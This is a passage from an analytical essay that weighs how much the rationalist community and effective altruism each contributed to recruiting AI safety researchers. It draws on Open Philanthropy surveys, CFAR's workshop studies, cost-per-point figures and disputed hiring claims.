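Organisations got 60–70% of the credit given to the 34 influences, writings got 20–30%, and groups and other meeting places got the rest. The list left out conversations with particular people. When Rose included these, using the top factors, they got about 30% of the credit and the organisations' share fell to about 40%. A mentor or friend may have come from either movement, so neither movement gets any of this 30% in the tiers.

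Open Philanthropy estimated that 45–50% of the top factors for respondents clearly related to effective altruism or nearby ideas, including rationalist ones. The rest, which included respondents' parents and temperaments, had no obvious connection with either movement.

The two movements also differed in how much people disliked them. Ten of the 34 influences were rationalist or close to it, and on average these ten drew more negative feelings than the others. Respondents also reported more often that these ten had hindered them. But some rationalist organisations and writings scored very well, and one of the low scores may have been due to chance, since few people had expressed any feeling about that influence.

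Hindrances accounted for less than a tenth of the points for nearly all the influences, so they barely affected the totals. But Rose described the data as mostly success stories, and the sample would not have included anyone whom a workshop or an online argument had driven away altogether. If rationalist influences annoyed even some of the people they helped, they may also have put off people the survey could not reach. The same could be true of effective altruism, though the survey gives less reason to suspect it.

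### One route or several

The survey had separate items for different parts of the rationality community: Yudkowsky's writing, LessWrong before 2017, LessWrong under its new team since 2017, CFAR, and rationalist meetups. Respondents were also asked to leave Yudkowsky's essays out of their ratings of LessWrong, which is difficult for someone who read the Sequences on that site and thinks of the two as one thing. CFAR and LessWrong are in the second tier partly because each was counted separately from the rest of the community.

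Points from different questions are easy to add together. Suppose someone says that Yudkowsky's essays and 80,000 Hours each helped a lot (10 points each), and that LessWrong and CFAR each helped (3 points each). The rationality community then gets 16 points to 80,000 Hours' 10, partly because the survey asks about the community's parts separately. A single question about the whole community could have earned it at most 10.

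Adding up the mentions of the three rationalist influences can count the same person up to three times. The number of people who mentioned at least one of them must lie between the largest single count and the sum of all three.

A second survey shows how much this matters. In 2023, Open Philanthropy asked about 350 people similar questions, this time having them pick their top four influences from a list. Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal by the organisation that runs LessWrong, quotes some of the results, which Open Philanthropy rounded to the nearest five.

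| Influence | Times chosen, 2023 |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 |
| University groups | 90 |
| EA conferences | 70 |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 |
| LessWrong, without Yudkowsky's writing | 40 |
| Lightcone's other work | 15 |

Counted separately, Yudkowsky ranks fifth and LessWrong sixth. Together, the last three rows give the rationality community 100 choices, ahead of the university groups and behind only 80,000 Hours. But effective altruism is also split across several rows. 80,000 Hours, the university groups and the conferences total 285 choices, even without Open Philanthropy, which funded both movements.

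More people credited effective altruism than the rationality community, however many of them chose more than one item. Between 45 and 100 people must have chosen at least one of the three rationalist items, and between 125 and 285 at least one of the three EA items. Counting other influences from the survey could change these ranges, but those influences would have to favour the rationality community heavily to reverse the order.

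Combining the rationalist items is also a problem for the indirect strategy, because some of the credit is for teaching people about AI. Lightcone Infrastructure describes AI as the biggest single topic on LessWrong. It estimates that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours with the public material to understand AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) well enough to contribute, and that by 2020 many people needed only 20 to 30 hours with the best posts. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, thought the site's sister forum for alignment research had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

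Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, one of the researchers Lightcone quotes, credits a 2018 guide to Paul Christiano's research as a major factor in his eventually working on Christiano's approach. Such a reader could truthfully name LessWrong as a top influence even if it had never taught them to reason better. Similarly, CFAR's joint programmes with MIRI were about AI from the start. As supporters add more of this credit to the rationality community's total, a smaller share of the total comes from teaching rationality to strangers.

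### What the credit cost

The tiers don't account for budgets. Lightcone Infrastructure also published some of Open Philanthropy's cost estimates from the 2020 survey, in dollars per weighted point.

| Programme | Cost per point |
|---|---|
| SPARC | $9 |
| LessWrong since 2017 | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| CEA, with the EA Forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

The cheapest and the most expensive programmes in the table both come from the rationality community. The SPARC summer camp relied mostly on volunteers, whose time isn't counted in its figure. Unpaid users write most of what people read on LessWrong. CFAR had to pay for residential workshops, and it spent about six times as much per point as LessWrong and three times as much as 80,000 Hours.

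These figures are averages, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar would buy. Doubling LessWrong's budget would not double the number of good essays, whereas CFAR could presumably run nearly twice as many workshops with twice the money. The table is also incomplete, because Open Philanthropy chose organisations partly by how easily it could get their budgets, and Lightcone removed one at that organisation's request. Still, the gap between writing and workshops is large enough to take seriously. Donors in 2013 were debating whether to fund workshops, and by these figures LessWrong was a better use of their money.

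Lightcone's own calculation for 2023 gave 6.8 choices per million dollars for itself and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. Lightcone called this "an abuse of numbers", and the two figures are too close to support a preference for either organization.

### First contact and student groups

Half the respondents who gave an age had heard of effective altruism or a related set of ideas by age 20, and the median year of first hearing was 2015. On average, respondents thought 16 would have been the best age for them to hear about it. Roughly a quarter heard through a personal contact, the most common source, and no single person had introduced more than two of them. A somewhat larger share than in the 2020 EA Survey came through LessWrong or HPMOR.

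These shares depend partly on how Open Philanthropy classified the stories. If a friend casually recommended HPMOR and the respondent loved it and went on to spend a lot of time on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy credited HPMOR. Crediting the friend instead would have made the rationality community's share smaller. Counting every story in which a friend, partner or relative played some part raises the share for personal contact to 36%.

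Thirteen respondents described encountering two sets of ideas independently, often rationality and effective altruism, or Bostrom's work and effective altruism. One might find LessWrong and GiveWell separately, for example, and only later learn that they were connected. This is the survey's most direct evidence of overlap, because these people could probably have come in through either movement alone. They make up only 6% of the sample, but respondents weren't asked whether this had happened to them, and Open Philanthropy guessed that the real figure was much higher. Many others had no chance to show that they belonged in this group, since someone who found LessWrong at 17 and was already planning a career in AI safety at 19 can't know whether a student group would have recruited them at 20.

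A few respondents came through neither movement. The popular blog Wait But Why, which had explained superintelligence using the work of Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, introduced half as many respondents to the ideas as Giving What We Can did. Another 4% first encountered them in a class, nearly always a philosophy class.

University groups got 65–75% of the credit given to EA groups, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone got 40–55%. A selection effect is likely here, because a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that running the group was how it had helped them.

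MIT is an exception. Relative to the size of its student body, it produced about twice as many respondents as Oxford or Cambridge, according to Open Philanthropy. Yet Rose named MIT as a place where a group might achieve much more, because four leading groups had received the vast majority of the credit given to groups at top universities. MIT's example suggests that able technical students can reach this work without a strong EA group on campus, though only about 15 respondents had been undergraduates there.

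### The years the survey missed

Rose thought that most of the influences had taken effect between 2015 and 2018. This timing probably lowers the rationality community's results most. People who read the Sequences in 2009 and were established in AI safety by 2015 were generally too early for the survey, and LessWrong's new team only started work in about 2017. Effective altruism already had a career service, conferences and student groups during this period. Given this, it is impressive that Yudkowsky's writing reached the top tier years after he had finished the Sequences.

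The 2023 survey was also too early to measure properly the effect of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Respondents in 2020 had typically taken two to four years between first hearing the ideas and coming to an adviser's attention. If that delay still held, most people who became curious about AI risk because of ChatGPT would not have qualified for a survey before 2025.

### More recent entrants

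It is no longer safe to assume that either movement supplies most newcomers. In the early 2010s, a student was unlikely to hear a serious argument about AI risk except from someone connected with one of the movements or with FHI. Since ChatGPT's release, the subject has been in the news constantly, and a student can decide to work on it before meeting anyone from either movement.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes part of the field's recent growth to public interest in large language models, but argues that the field would have grown much less without fieldbuilding, the work of recruiting and training people for it. As evidence, it cites a survey by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in which over 60% of several hundred respondents named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path.

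These surveys are strong evidence that fieldbuilding projects matter to the people who pass through them, but weaker evidence about the rationality and EA movements, because a "fieldbuilding project" could be an EA student group, a rationality workshop or a technical AI course with no ties to either. Coefficient Giving, which funds such projects, also chose whom to survey. Its *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes the respondents to its 2020 and 2023 surveys as including employees of AI companies, staff at leading AI safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. Coefficient Giving wanted the surveys partly to evaluate its own grants. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the results, since it is one of these projects and Coefficient Giving is its main funder, as it discloses in *Grantmaking for AI safety*.

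In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, ran separate surveys of alignment researchers and effective altruists. It gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, more than $10,000 in total, so over 250 people must have taken part. Separate samples are useful for comparing what the two groups think but less useful for tracing how people came to the field, because an alignment researcher who now belongs to effective altruism may have joined it after choosing to work on alignment.

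Yudkowsky is still an unusual recruiter in the rationality community. In April 2022 he published a very pessimistic post about humanity's chances, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote that he would not be surprised if most people who entered alignment over the following year had done so mainly because of the post. Many people had told him they had not realised how bad the situation was, or had assumed that MIRI was dealing with it.

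Wentworth was relying on occasional conversations, and a regular LessWrong writer presumably meets a disproportionate number of its readers. But Lightcone Infrastructure also reports that activity on LessWrong peaked in 2023, which it attributes to ChatGPT and two other pieces by Yudkowsky, one of them in *TIME*. If Wentworth is even partly right, the community was recruiting well, though by appealing to people directly about AI, the method Yudkowsky had given up on in 2009 in favour of teaching people to reason.

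Many newcomers now enter through fellowships and courses, where the movements' contribution is harder to isolate. Applicants can say where they heard of a programme, but they may have learned of AI risk somewhere else. The programmes may also depend on the movements. Lightcone, for example, provided free office space to MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety. One fellow who worked there, Garrett Baker, later praised a story about an AI takeover, "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", as very influential. The essayist Gwern had written it at a retreat that Lightcone hosted, partly because other guests had trouble imagining how such a takeover might happen. A fellow who learned about AI risk from the news could use that office and read that story without joining either movement, and a form that asked only about first contact would not record the rationality community's part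 in either.

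## Results of the training and career programmes

People who credit a workshop with their career might have changed direction without it. CFAR tried to address this by surveying participants before they arrived and again about a year later, first in a small randomised trial and then in a larger study with no control group. The results give some support to the idea that the workshops helped people run their lives better, but very little evidence about judgement on confusing questions, the skill that Salamon thought AI safety was short of.

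### The trial of 2012

In the summer of 2012 CFAR admitted some applicants at random, then surveyed both the admitted and the rejected applicants, along with their friends. *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by CFAR's research associate Keys, reports that the trial found gains in emotional stability and in general self-efficacy, the tendency to see problems as solvable and oneself as able to solve them. Keys warned against reading much into these gains because the trial was small and measured many outcomes. If a workshop has no effect on any of twenty outcomes, one of them will still look significant on average at the usual 5% threshold.

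CFAR also tried to measure judgement. Staff interviewed participants about intellectual topics before the workshop and rated their answers for epistemic rationality. The ratings were unreliable and took a lot of work, so CFAR never repeated the interviews afterwards. It didn't publish the trial at the time, which staff later called a mistake. Meanwhile, its website claimed that CFAR was breaking new ground by using randomised trials to study rationality training. When a reader pointed out that no such trials had appeared in print, CFAR agreed that it should not make the claim.

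### A year after the workshop

The larger study covered the four-day workshops from February 2014 to April 2015. Before attending, 196 people filled in a survey, and 135 of them (69%) filled in another an average of 361 days later. Their average age was about 27. CFAR did not randomise admissions this time, because it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year.

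The table gives some of the results as effect sizes. Each is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores before the workshop, so an effect of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the original group. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Measure | Effect size | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
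| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

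These numbers fit what individual participants reported. A year after his workshop, Kuhn (2014) wrote that he used to forget appointments and leave important tasks until the last minute, but now hardly ever did. He had tried to fix the problem before and failed.

The two largest effects, on thinking about obstacles in advance and on treating emotions as useful information, are also among the least trustworthy. CFAR teaches both, so participants know which answers are the good ones, and Keys therefore advised readers to put less weight on these results. Measures that depend less on opinion, such as income, hardly changed, though a year is a short time in which to earn more.

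The reasoning puzzle is the only measure in the table that tests thinking directly. Participants were told that Jack is looking at Anne, Anne is looking at George, Jack is married and George is not. They were then asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell. Of those asked before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of those asked afterwards. To stop people from learning the answer, Keys gave the question to half the sample before the workshop and to the other half after it, which left each group so small that the difference could easily be chance. He also tested for three common biases, but could not detect any of them in the sample even before the workshop, so he could not tell whether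 the training reduced them.

There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway. The share of participants in a relationship rose from 58% to 67%, for example, but some 27-year-olds will find a partner in any given year. Keys checked for this in several ways. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 a year at this age, far less than the 0.24 he found. If participants had been improving steadily anyway, those who answered the second survey after fifteen months should have improved more than those who answered after six, but they had not.

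Keys also considered the people who never replied. He combined twelve measures, mostly ones that had improved, into an overall score with an effect of 0.54. If the non-respondents had not changed, the effect would fall to about 0.37. But when CFAR followed up with participants from the last two workshops until 88% had answered, the average for those workshops was still 0.54.

The hardest possibility to rule out is that people might sign up for a workshop when they feel stuck and then recover, as most people would without one. Keys asked CFAR's staff whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. Of the five who replied, three said high and two said low, and all stressed that they were guessing. One reader suggested comparing participants with people who had been accepted but could not attend because of scheduling conflicts, which seems the best idea short of randomising.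 CFAR doubted that it could find enough such people.

My own reading would be generous on competence, if the friends' reports agreed. CFAR was still collecting those when Keys wrote.

The workshops probably made people somewhat better organised and more content with their work, but hardly anyone has measured whether they made people better at judging arguments about AI.

### The case studies of January 2017

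A month after announcing its turn to AI safety, CFAR published *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (2017), in which it described alumni at three organisations and asked them what they would have done if they had never met CFAR.

MIRI had six research fellows at the time. Three of them gave fairly definite answers.

| Researcher | Before attending | Guess at life without CFAR |
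|---|---|---|
| Jessica Taylor | In the Bay Area rationality community, planning to work at Google | Would probably have joined MIRI later, with a 10–50% chance of never joining |
| Scott Garrabrant | Mathematics student who had made progress on MIRI's problems | Would most likely have joined half a year later, or taken a postdoc |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Choosing between academia and data science, with friends around MIRI | 30% chance of working at MIRI, instead of 60% |

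If LaVictoire's figures are right, and CFAR did not put him off in any other way, there was an even chance that he would have joined anyway. On those assumptions, he and Taylor together count as 0.6 to 1 additional researchers, plus any time they saved. That is a good result for two workshop places, but less than the two researchers a simple count of alumni would give.

The most detailed story is about Benya Fallenstein, the first major researcher MIRI hired after it narrowed its mission. She had already collaborated with MIRI, which wanted to employ her full time, but leaving her doctoral programme felt impossible for reasons she couldn't put into words. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, she talked it through with a CFAR staff member using goal factoring, a technique in which a person lists the purposes a choice serves and looks for other ways to meet them. She worked out what was bothering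 her, saw that she could fix it, and made plans to join MIRI. The technique plausibly helped her make that decision, but MIRI had already found her.

CFAR then helped bring in another recruit, Nate Soares, after Fallenstein asked about him. He joined MIRI in 2014 and became its executive director a year later. Soares guessed that without Fallenstein he would have taken at least a couple of years longer to get involved. He also guessed that 5–10% of MIRI's research output came from CFAR making staff more effective. In the earlier formula, this puts *g*, the gain in the value of each person's work, at roughly 0.05 to 0.11, well below the 0.25 in the invented example. Even this estimate may be biased, because MIRI had helped to create CFAR.

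The claim about the Future of Life Institute has more links:

1. Members of Boston's LessWrong group attended workshops from 2011 onwards, and the group became more active.
2. In 2013 several of them set up a shared house called Citadel.
3. That autumn Victoria Krakovna, who lived there, met Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark, who had been to a workshop in March.
4. They founded the institute with two others in 2014, and volunteers, some of them from Citadel, helped to organise its conference in Puerto Rico.
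5. The conference led to Musk's $10 million for AI safety research, to which Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million.

Each link in this chain is plausible, but the chain as a whole is less certain. If each of the four later links had a 70% chance of depending on the one before it, the chance that the money depended on the workshops would be about 24%. Tallinn, Tegmark and a third founder, Anthony Aguirre, had also worked together on a conference in 2011 and already wanted to do something more about existential risk. Krakovna thought that without the rationality community the institute would probably have taken a different form and the January 2015 conference might not have happened, but that some of the founders would most likely have tried something. Tegmark was less cautious and called CFAR "instrumental in the birth" of the institute.

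Even by Tegmark's account, CFAR contributed mainly by bringing people together. The founders met people who cared about the same problem and saw that volunteers could do much of the work. Some of those volunteers came from universities and EA groups, so the founders may have needed both movements.

Arbital was a small start-up building a website for discussing complicated subjects. All four members of its team had attended CFAR programmes. Eric Rogstad thought that without them he would have had an ordinary software job and given a tenth of his income to charity, partly to MIRI. Stephanie Zolayvar expected she would still have been at Google in Seattle, giving money away, unless something like an EA conference had changed her path. Another founder, Alexei Andreev, had given mainly to MIRI before he stopped earning to give.

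These are strong claims about causation, since three people left paid jobs for something they would not otherwise have considered, or would have considered only later. But a donor should subtract what the three would otherwise have given. The team also abandoned Arbital soon afterwards, so its value to AI safety was probably small.

CFAR chose to profile participants who had succeeded, so someone who left a useful job after a workshop and achieved nothing would not have appeared in the profiles.

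### Who was already on the way

CFAR assessed its impact more systematically later that year, when it surveyed all 894 of its alumni for its *2017 Impact Report* (CFAR, 2017). It counted people as having an "increase in expected impact" if they were on a high-impact path that was substantially better than their old one and CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Staff judged this from the answers and found 159 such people, or 18% of alumni. Of these, 15 had worked or collaborated with MIRI, and 28 had taken concrete steps towards technical AI safety but did not yet have a job or a track record in it. Another 32 qualified through donations, usually of at least $5,000.

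About half the alumni did not answer, so the true number could be higher. It could also be lower, because the staff were assessing their own work, often from only a few lines of text.

CFAR then interviewed alumni whose work seemed especially valuable. It approached 29 people, dropped five because CFAR had not affected their paths much, and completed 22 profiles. The interviewers asked each person to imagine a "counterfactual you", partly to discourage them from crediting CFAR out of politeness. An agreeable person would readily say that their counterfactual self would also be doing valuable things.

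Twelve of the 22 worked directly on AI safety. All twelve knew about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. This is a problem for the indirect strategy, because none of CFAR's own best examples first heard of AI risk at a workshop. However, people who took up the subject more slowly after a workshop might not have reached prominent jobs by 2017, and some of the twelve may have first learned of AI risk from the essays in the Sequences. The workshops do seem to have helped people pursue a subject they already knew about.

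Staff had already identified most of the 22 as unusually promising when they arrived. Among alumni who had been involved in either movement beforehand, 32% had an increase in expected impact, compared with 14% of the rest. Programmes that focused on AI produced about 3.3 times as much weighted impact per participant as the ordinary workshops. Selection could explain much of that ratio, since those programmes chose people interested in AI, and CFAR acknowledged that its predictors might not be causes.

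### Looking for researchers directly

CFAR and MIRI started the MIRI Summer Fellows Program in 2015, with funding from MIRI. Garrabrant attended that year, decided to join MIRI and finished his doctorate in five months instead of a year. In remarks that Timelines Wiki quotes, Open Philanthropy expressed doubts about CFAR's management and said it had seen only limited improvement over two years, with this programme as a possible exception.

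CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) described a sixteen-day retreat for mathematicians and programmers who already had "a serious interest in making technical progress" on AI alignment. Participants studied CFAR's material and MIRI's view of the problem, then worked with MIRI's staff on open research questions for several days.

AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which started in February 2018, recruited more broadly. Most participants were programmers, but some were mathematicians or physicists, and none needed a previous interest in AI safety. The curriculum was about half rationality and half alignment. AIRCS held eight workshops in 2018, and MIRI (2019) reported eight more in 2019 and plans for ten in 2020.

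The early numbers were small. CFAR's *August Newsletter* counted eight alumni in new full-time AI safety jobs, roughly half of whom said the workshops had played a substantial role. By December 2019, according to CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans*, twelve graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and six had gone to MIRI. CFAR thought the workshops had played "a non-trivial causal role" in nine of the twelve cases. The rise from roughly half to three quarters does not mean that the workshops had become more influential, because the later figure used a lower bar and relied on CFAR's judgement rather than the alumni's.

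Nine people from about sixteen workshops is roughly one for every two workshops, which could still be well worth paying for in a field with so few researchers. The number would have been higher, but three of the twelve had left their positions by then, two of them because an internship had ended. Others might have arrived later, as people from earlier programmes often had.

Some of the benefit to MIRI came from recruitment rather than teaching. An employer learns much more about a programmer from several days together than from an interview, and CFAR listed this among the advantages. Even if participants learned nothing, a workshop could be useful if it introduced MIRI to people it would not otherwise have met and helped it choose among them.

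The same progress report shows how far a count of alumni can mislead. CFAR listed 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind and a research centre at Berkeley, 38 of whom had attended some kind of workshop. It claimed a non-trivial causal role in the careers of at least 15 of those 38. By CFAR's own estimate, which may be too low or too high, attendance had made no clear difference to the careers of more than half the attendees.

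The cost per recruit is harder to find. CFAR spent about a third of its staff time on AIRCS in 2018 and 2019, but this leaves out MIRI's staff, travel and accommodation, and nobody seems to have published a total. Dividing an ordinary workshop's budget by its number of recruits doesn't give the cost either, because paying customers covered part of the budget. In 2014 CFAR spent about $840,000 and took in about $435,000 from nine workshops.

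In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, returned to the indirect strategy with a much less expensive experiment. It recommended a $28,000 grant to give printed copies of HPMOR to the winners of two international mathematics competitions for school pupils. Habryka, who recommended the grant, thought that the book had drawn able people into the community before and that olympiad winners were among the most promising readers one could find. The grant would have been very good value if it led to even one additional researcher.

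HPMOR is free online, so some of those winners would have read it anyway, and others may find fan fiction an odd thing for a charity to hand out. The larger problem is that nobody could tell whether the giveaway had worked, because a sixteen-year-old who read the book in 2019 and joined an AI laboratory in 2026 would have heard about AI risk from many other sources by then.

### How 80,000 Hours counts

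The effective altruism route's main measure was the "significant plan change". In its *Annual review December 2017* (2017), 80,000 Hours counted one whenever someone reported having switched career plans because of the organisation and expected to have more social impact as a result. Staff then rated each change 0.1, 1 or 10 for its size and expected impact.

 The person therefore supplied the claim about cause, and the staff supplied the estimate of value.

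*Is EA Growing?* (2017) gives 184.8 impact-adjusted changes for the year to August 2015, 631.3 for the next year and 1,202 for the year after that. These totals depend heavily on the ratings. If all three used the same ratings, 1,202 points could mean about 120 people with the highest rating or about 12,000 with the lowest. The growth is impressive either way, but the totals cannot be converted into a number of AI safety researchers because they cover every cause, and a doctor who moved into global health could earn as many points as a programmer who moved into AI safety.

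Self-reports were the main evidence from the beginning. 80,000 Hours (2014) asked supporters how their plan changes had come about and received thirty very positive testimonials, which it took as a strong show of support. The testimonials show that some people valued the advice, but they come from the people who liked it most.

80,000 Hours argued that it did not need to subtract much for what people would have done otherwise, because careers differ enormously in impact and someone who switches may do two or even ten times as much good. If the new career is *k* times as good as the old one, the switch adds 1 − 1/*k* of the new career's value. That is half when *k* is 2 and nine tenths when *k* is 10, so the necessary discount is only 10–50%.

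This is right for someone who would have stayed in the old career. If someone would have found the new career anyway, perhaps through LessWrong or a friend, the advice added nothing, however large *k* is. If the chance of that is *p*, the share added becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − 1/*k*). With *k* at 10 and *p* at one half, it drops from 90% to 45%. The overlap between the two routes affects *p*, and the plan-change count accounts for that overlap only by asking people whether they changed because of 80,000 Hours.

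CFAR borrowed the 0.1-to-10 scale for its own impact report and found that it helped only a little. Staff could not confidently agree whether an outstanding person should count as 10, 80 or 200, and the choice would have dominated the total. The two organisations' figures are also not comparable. CFAR's staff decided whether a person's new path was good enough and whether CFAR had made a difference, while 80,000 Hours started from what the person reported. A table of cost per entrant would therefore compare a programmer with a job at MIRI to a student with a new plan. Open Philanthropy's later estimates of cost per point, which favoured 80,000 Hours over CFAR, are easier to compare because they were based on the same people's answers to the same questions about both organisations.

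The two programmes also supplied each other with people. Peter McIntyre was a medical student in Australia with a strong interest in effective altruism when he attended a CFAR workshop in January 2015. There he met organisers of the movement's main conference. He went on to run its Melbourne event and later became director of coaching at 80,000 Hours. He thought that without CFAR he would, more likely than not, have finished medical school first. Anyone he later advised into AI safety would appear in 80,000 Hours' count, though part of the credit belongs under *d*, the people who come through effective altruism because of the rationality programmes.

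### Since 2020

CFAR's run of workshops ended abruptly in 2020. In February, Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $375,000 in what it called an exit grant, enough for about a year. In June, with the pandemic preventing residential events, the staff went on sabbatical. Burnout was already a problem by then, and five of the thirteen long-term employees who had left by the end of 2019 gave it as a substantial reason. CFAR tried online coaching, and in 2022 it invited applications for workshops in Prague, but it did not return to regular work until 2025.

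The new organisation is much smaller, with eight part-time staff in early 2026 according to an AI-generated summary on Longterm Wiki, which may be unreliable. Salamon is again leading the organisation, which sometimes calls itself aCFAR, for "a Center for Applied Rationality". It describes its programme as a set of experiments, and one of its interests is "who-ness", which seems to mean whatever makes a person's judgement and choices their own. This is very different from hiring programmers for MIRI, and it may partly answer the old complaint that CFAR steered people towards its own conclusions. One donor to the revived CFAR welcomed the plan but thought it overlooked how people will now use AI systems to help them make estimates, test plans and settle disagreements.

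In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people to make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) go well. It had advised people on AI for years, but as one of several causes that a reader might choose after comparing them. It kept its older advice on other problems online, so a student who wants to work on malaria can still use the site, but most of the new material will be about AI.

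## First-hand disputes and outside studies

In 2019 two members of the rationality community told Chris Leong that effective altruism had done less for AI safety than it seemed to have. Leong (2019) wrote up the conversation in *Rationality, EA and being a movement*, merging the two into one speaker for simplicity. All three thought the long-term future mattered overwhelmingly, so they disagreed only about how to find people to work on it.

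Leong had begun by comparing what the two movements had built. Effective altruism had conferences with hundreds of attendees and a waiting list, groups at the most prominent universities, a funder worth billions and too many organisations to keep track of. LessWrong had almost no university groups and no conference, even in its home town. At some EA conferences, half the people seemed to want to become AI safety researchers.

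The rationalists answered that little of the progress so far had come from anything like a mass movement. They said that Slate Star Codex, which leading intellectuals praised, was the work of one man who had tried to limit the growth of the community around it. By their account, Yudkowsky had influenced Bostrom's *Superintelligence* more than effective altruism had, and CFAR had helped develop one of the founders of the Future of Life Institute. They added that CFAR mentors and alumni made up around half of Open Philanthropy's recent hires, while 80,000 Hours, with its large pool of effective altruists, had supplied people only for non-research roles such as operations.

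### The hiring claim

Only the last of these claims included a number. A CEA employee, replying in a personal capacity, thought the figure for CFAR seemed high and named two new researchers with backgrounds in effective altruism, Bastian Stern, who had founded a Giving What We Can chapter as a student, and Jacob Trefethen, who had been a member of it. The employee asked whether they would have heard about the job without a movement to join. Open Philanthropy had also emailed people through EA networks, perhaps 300 or 400 by the employee's estimate. The employee had received one of these emails, which mentioned their experience founding and leading an EA student group.

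Levine (2019), in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*, confirms that Stern founded the Cambridge chapter. Levine profiled thirteen new staff, four of them research analysts, without mentioning CFAR. The omission proves little, because the profiles are short and a four-day workshop is easy to leave out. But nobody in the exchange listed the CFAR alumni either, and Leong later said he had no independent confirmation of any of the factual claims, so the figure remains unverified.

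Even if the "around half" figure is correct, it may describe very few people. Muehlhauser reported in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that Open Philanthropy hired five people from that year's round. If the rationalists meant these five, "around half" is two or three people. If two of the five were CFAR alumni, a 95% confidence interval for the share of alumni among similarly suitable people would run from about 5% to 85%.

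The round is better evidence of the importance of networks in general. Of the 58 applicants who did best on the work tests, 90% had found the advertisement through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none through cold outreach. Muehlhauser did not divide those networks between CFAR and effective altruism, and many people in them presumably belonged to both. He also suspected that one test had unduly rewarded familiarity with particular ideas, which would favour applicants who had spent years around either movement, even if they reasoned no better than others.

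Nearly everyone on the three-month trial had to evaluate Open Philanthropy's programme on farm animal welfare. The job was not AI safety research, though at least two of the new analysts later studied the progress of AI.

Open Philanthropy's own statements suggest that it saw effective altruism as the wider network. In *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky told would-be applicants that getting to know people in effective altruism would improve their chances of a useful referral. The CEA employee wondered whether Open Philanthropy would mention CFAR's value as a source of recruits the next time it funded CFAR. Open Philanthropy made one more grant, in February 2020, but largely to support CFAR as part of the EA route. The main reason given in the grant notice was that Open Philanthropy believed the workshops introduced people to effective altruism, or strengthened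 their ties to it, and hoped that some very able participants would then choose more valuable careers.

### What individual histories can show

The CEA employee, a finalist for the analyst job, had attended a CFAR workshop and a reunion, run operations for two more workshops, and founded two EA groups. If Open Philanthropy had made an offer, the rationalists and CEA could both have correctly counted the employee, as a CFAR alumnus and a student organiser respectively.

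Other careers seem easier to classify. Stern looks like a clear case of the EA route. Joseph Carlsmith, another of the new analysts, had studied philosophy and worked at FHI, which had close ties to both movements. Catherine Olsson, who joined Open Philanthropy to work on risks from advanced AI, had been an engineer at Google Brain and OpenAI, and nothing in her profile connects her with either movement. But an employer's profile lists jobs and degrees, so it would not show what someone read as a teenager or which friend recommended it.

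Some people now get involved in AI safety first and effective altruism second. A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* met someone at a 2023 EA conference in London who had already done an AI safety fellowship. This person hadn't realised the conference would cover AI safety until somebody suggested going. A survey that recruited at the conference could easily have misclassified this person as having entered AI safety through effective altruism.

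The best-known stories point to the rationality community. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent researchers say that Yudkowsky's writing, including HPMOR, was formative in their decision to join the field. (Transformer is a publication about AI funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.) This is good evidence that the rationality community has brought important people into the field, but it doesn't show how many, because "many" could be a tenth of the prominent researchers or half of them.

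Collecting more stories would not solve the problem, because the more striking ones are more likely to be told and published. Someone who stayed up all night reading a Harry Potter fan novel will probably tell people about it, and a journalist will probably print the story. People are less likely to ask about a route that began with a supervisor's grant for AI safety, and the account is less interesting. A writer who picks five careers to illustrate the possible routes will also make each route look well represented, whatever the true proportions are.

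### A few exceptional people or many willing ones

The rationalists cared about who had been hired because they thought AI safety depended on a small number of very good researchers. They asked Leong whether a small team of elite researchers or a much larger group of science enthusiasts would be more likely to build a nuclear bomb. He agreed that most effective altruists interested in AI were just enthusiasts, but said that some percentage of a very large number would become successful researchers. The rationalists thought he overestimated that percentage because he underestimated how hard the work was.

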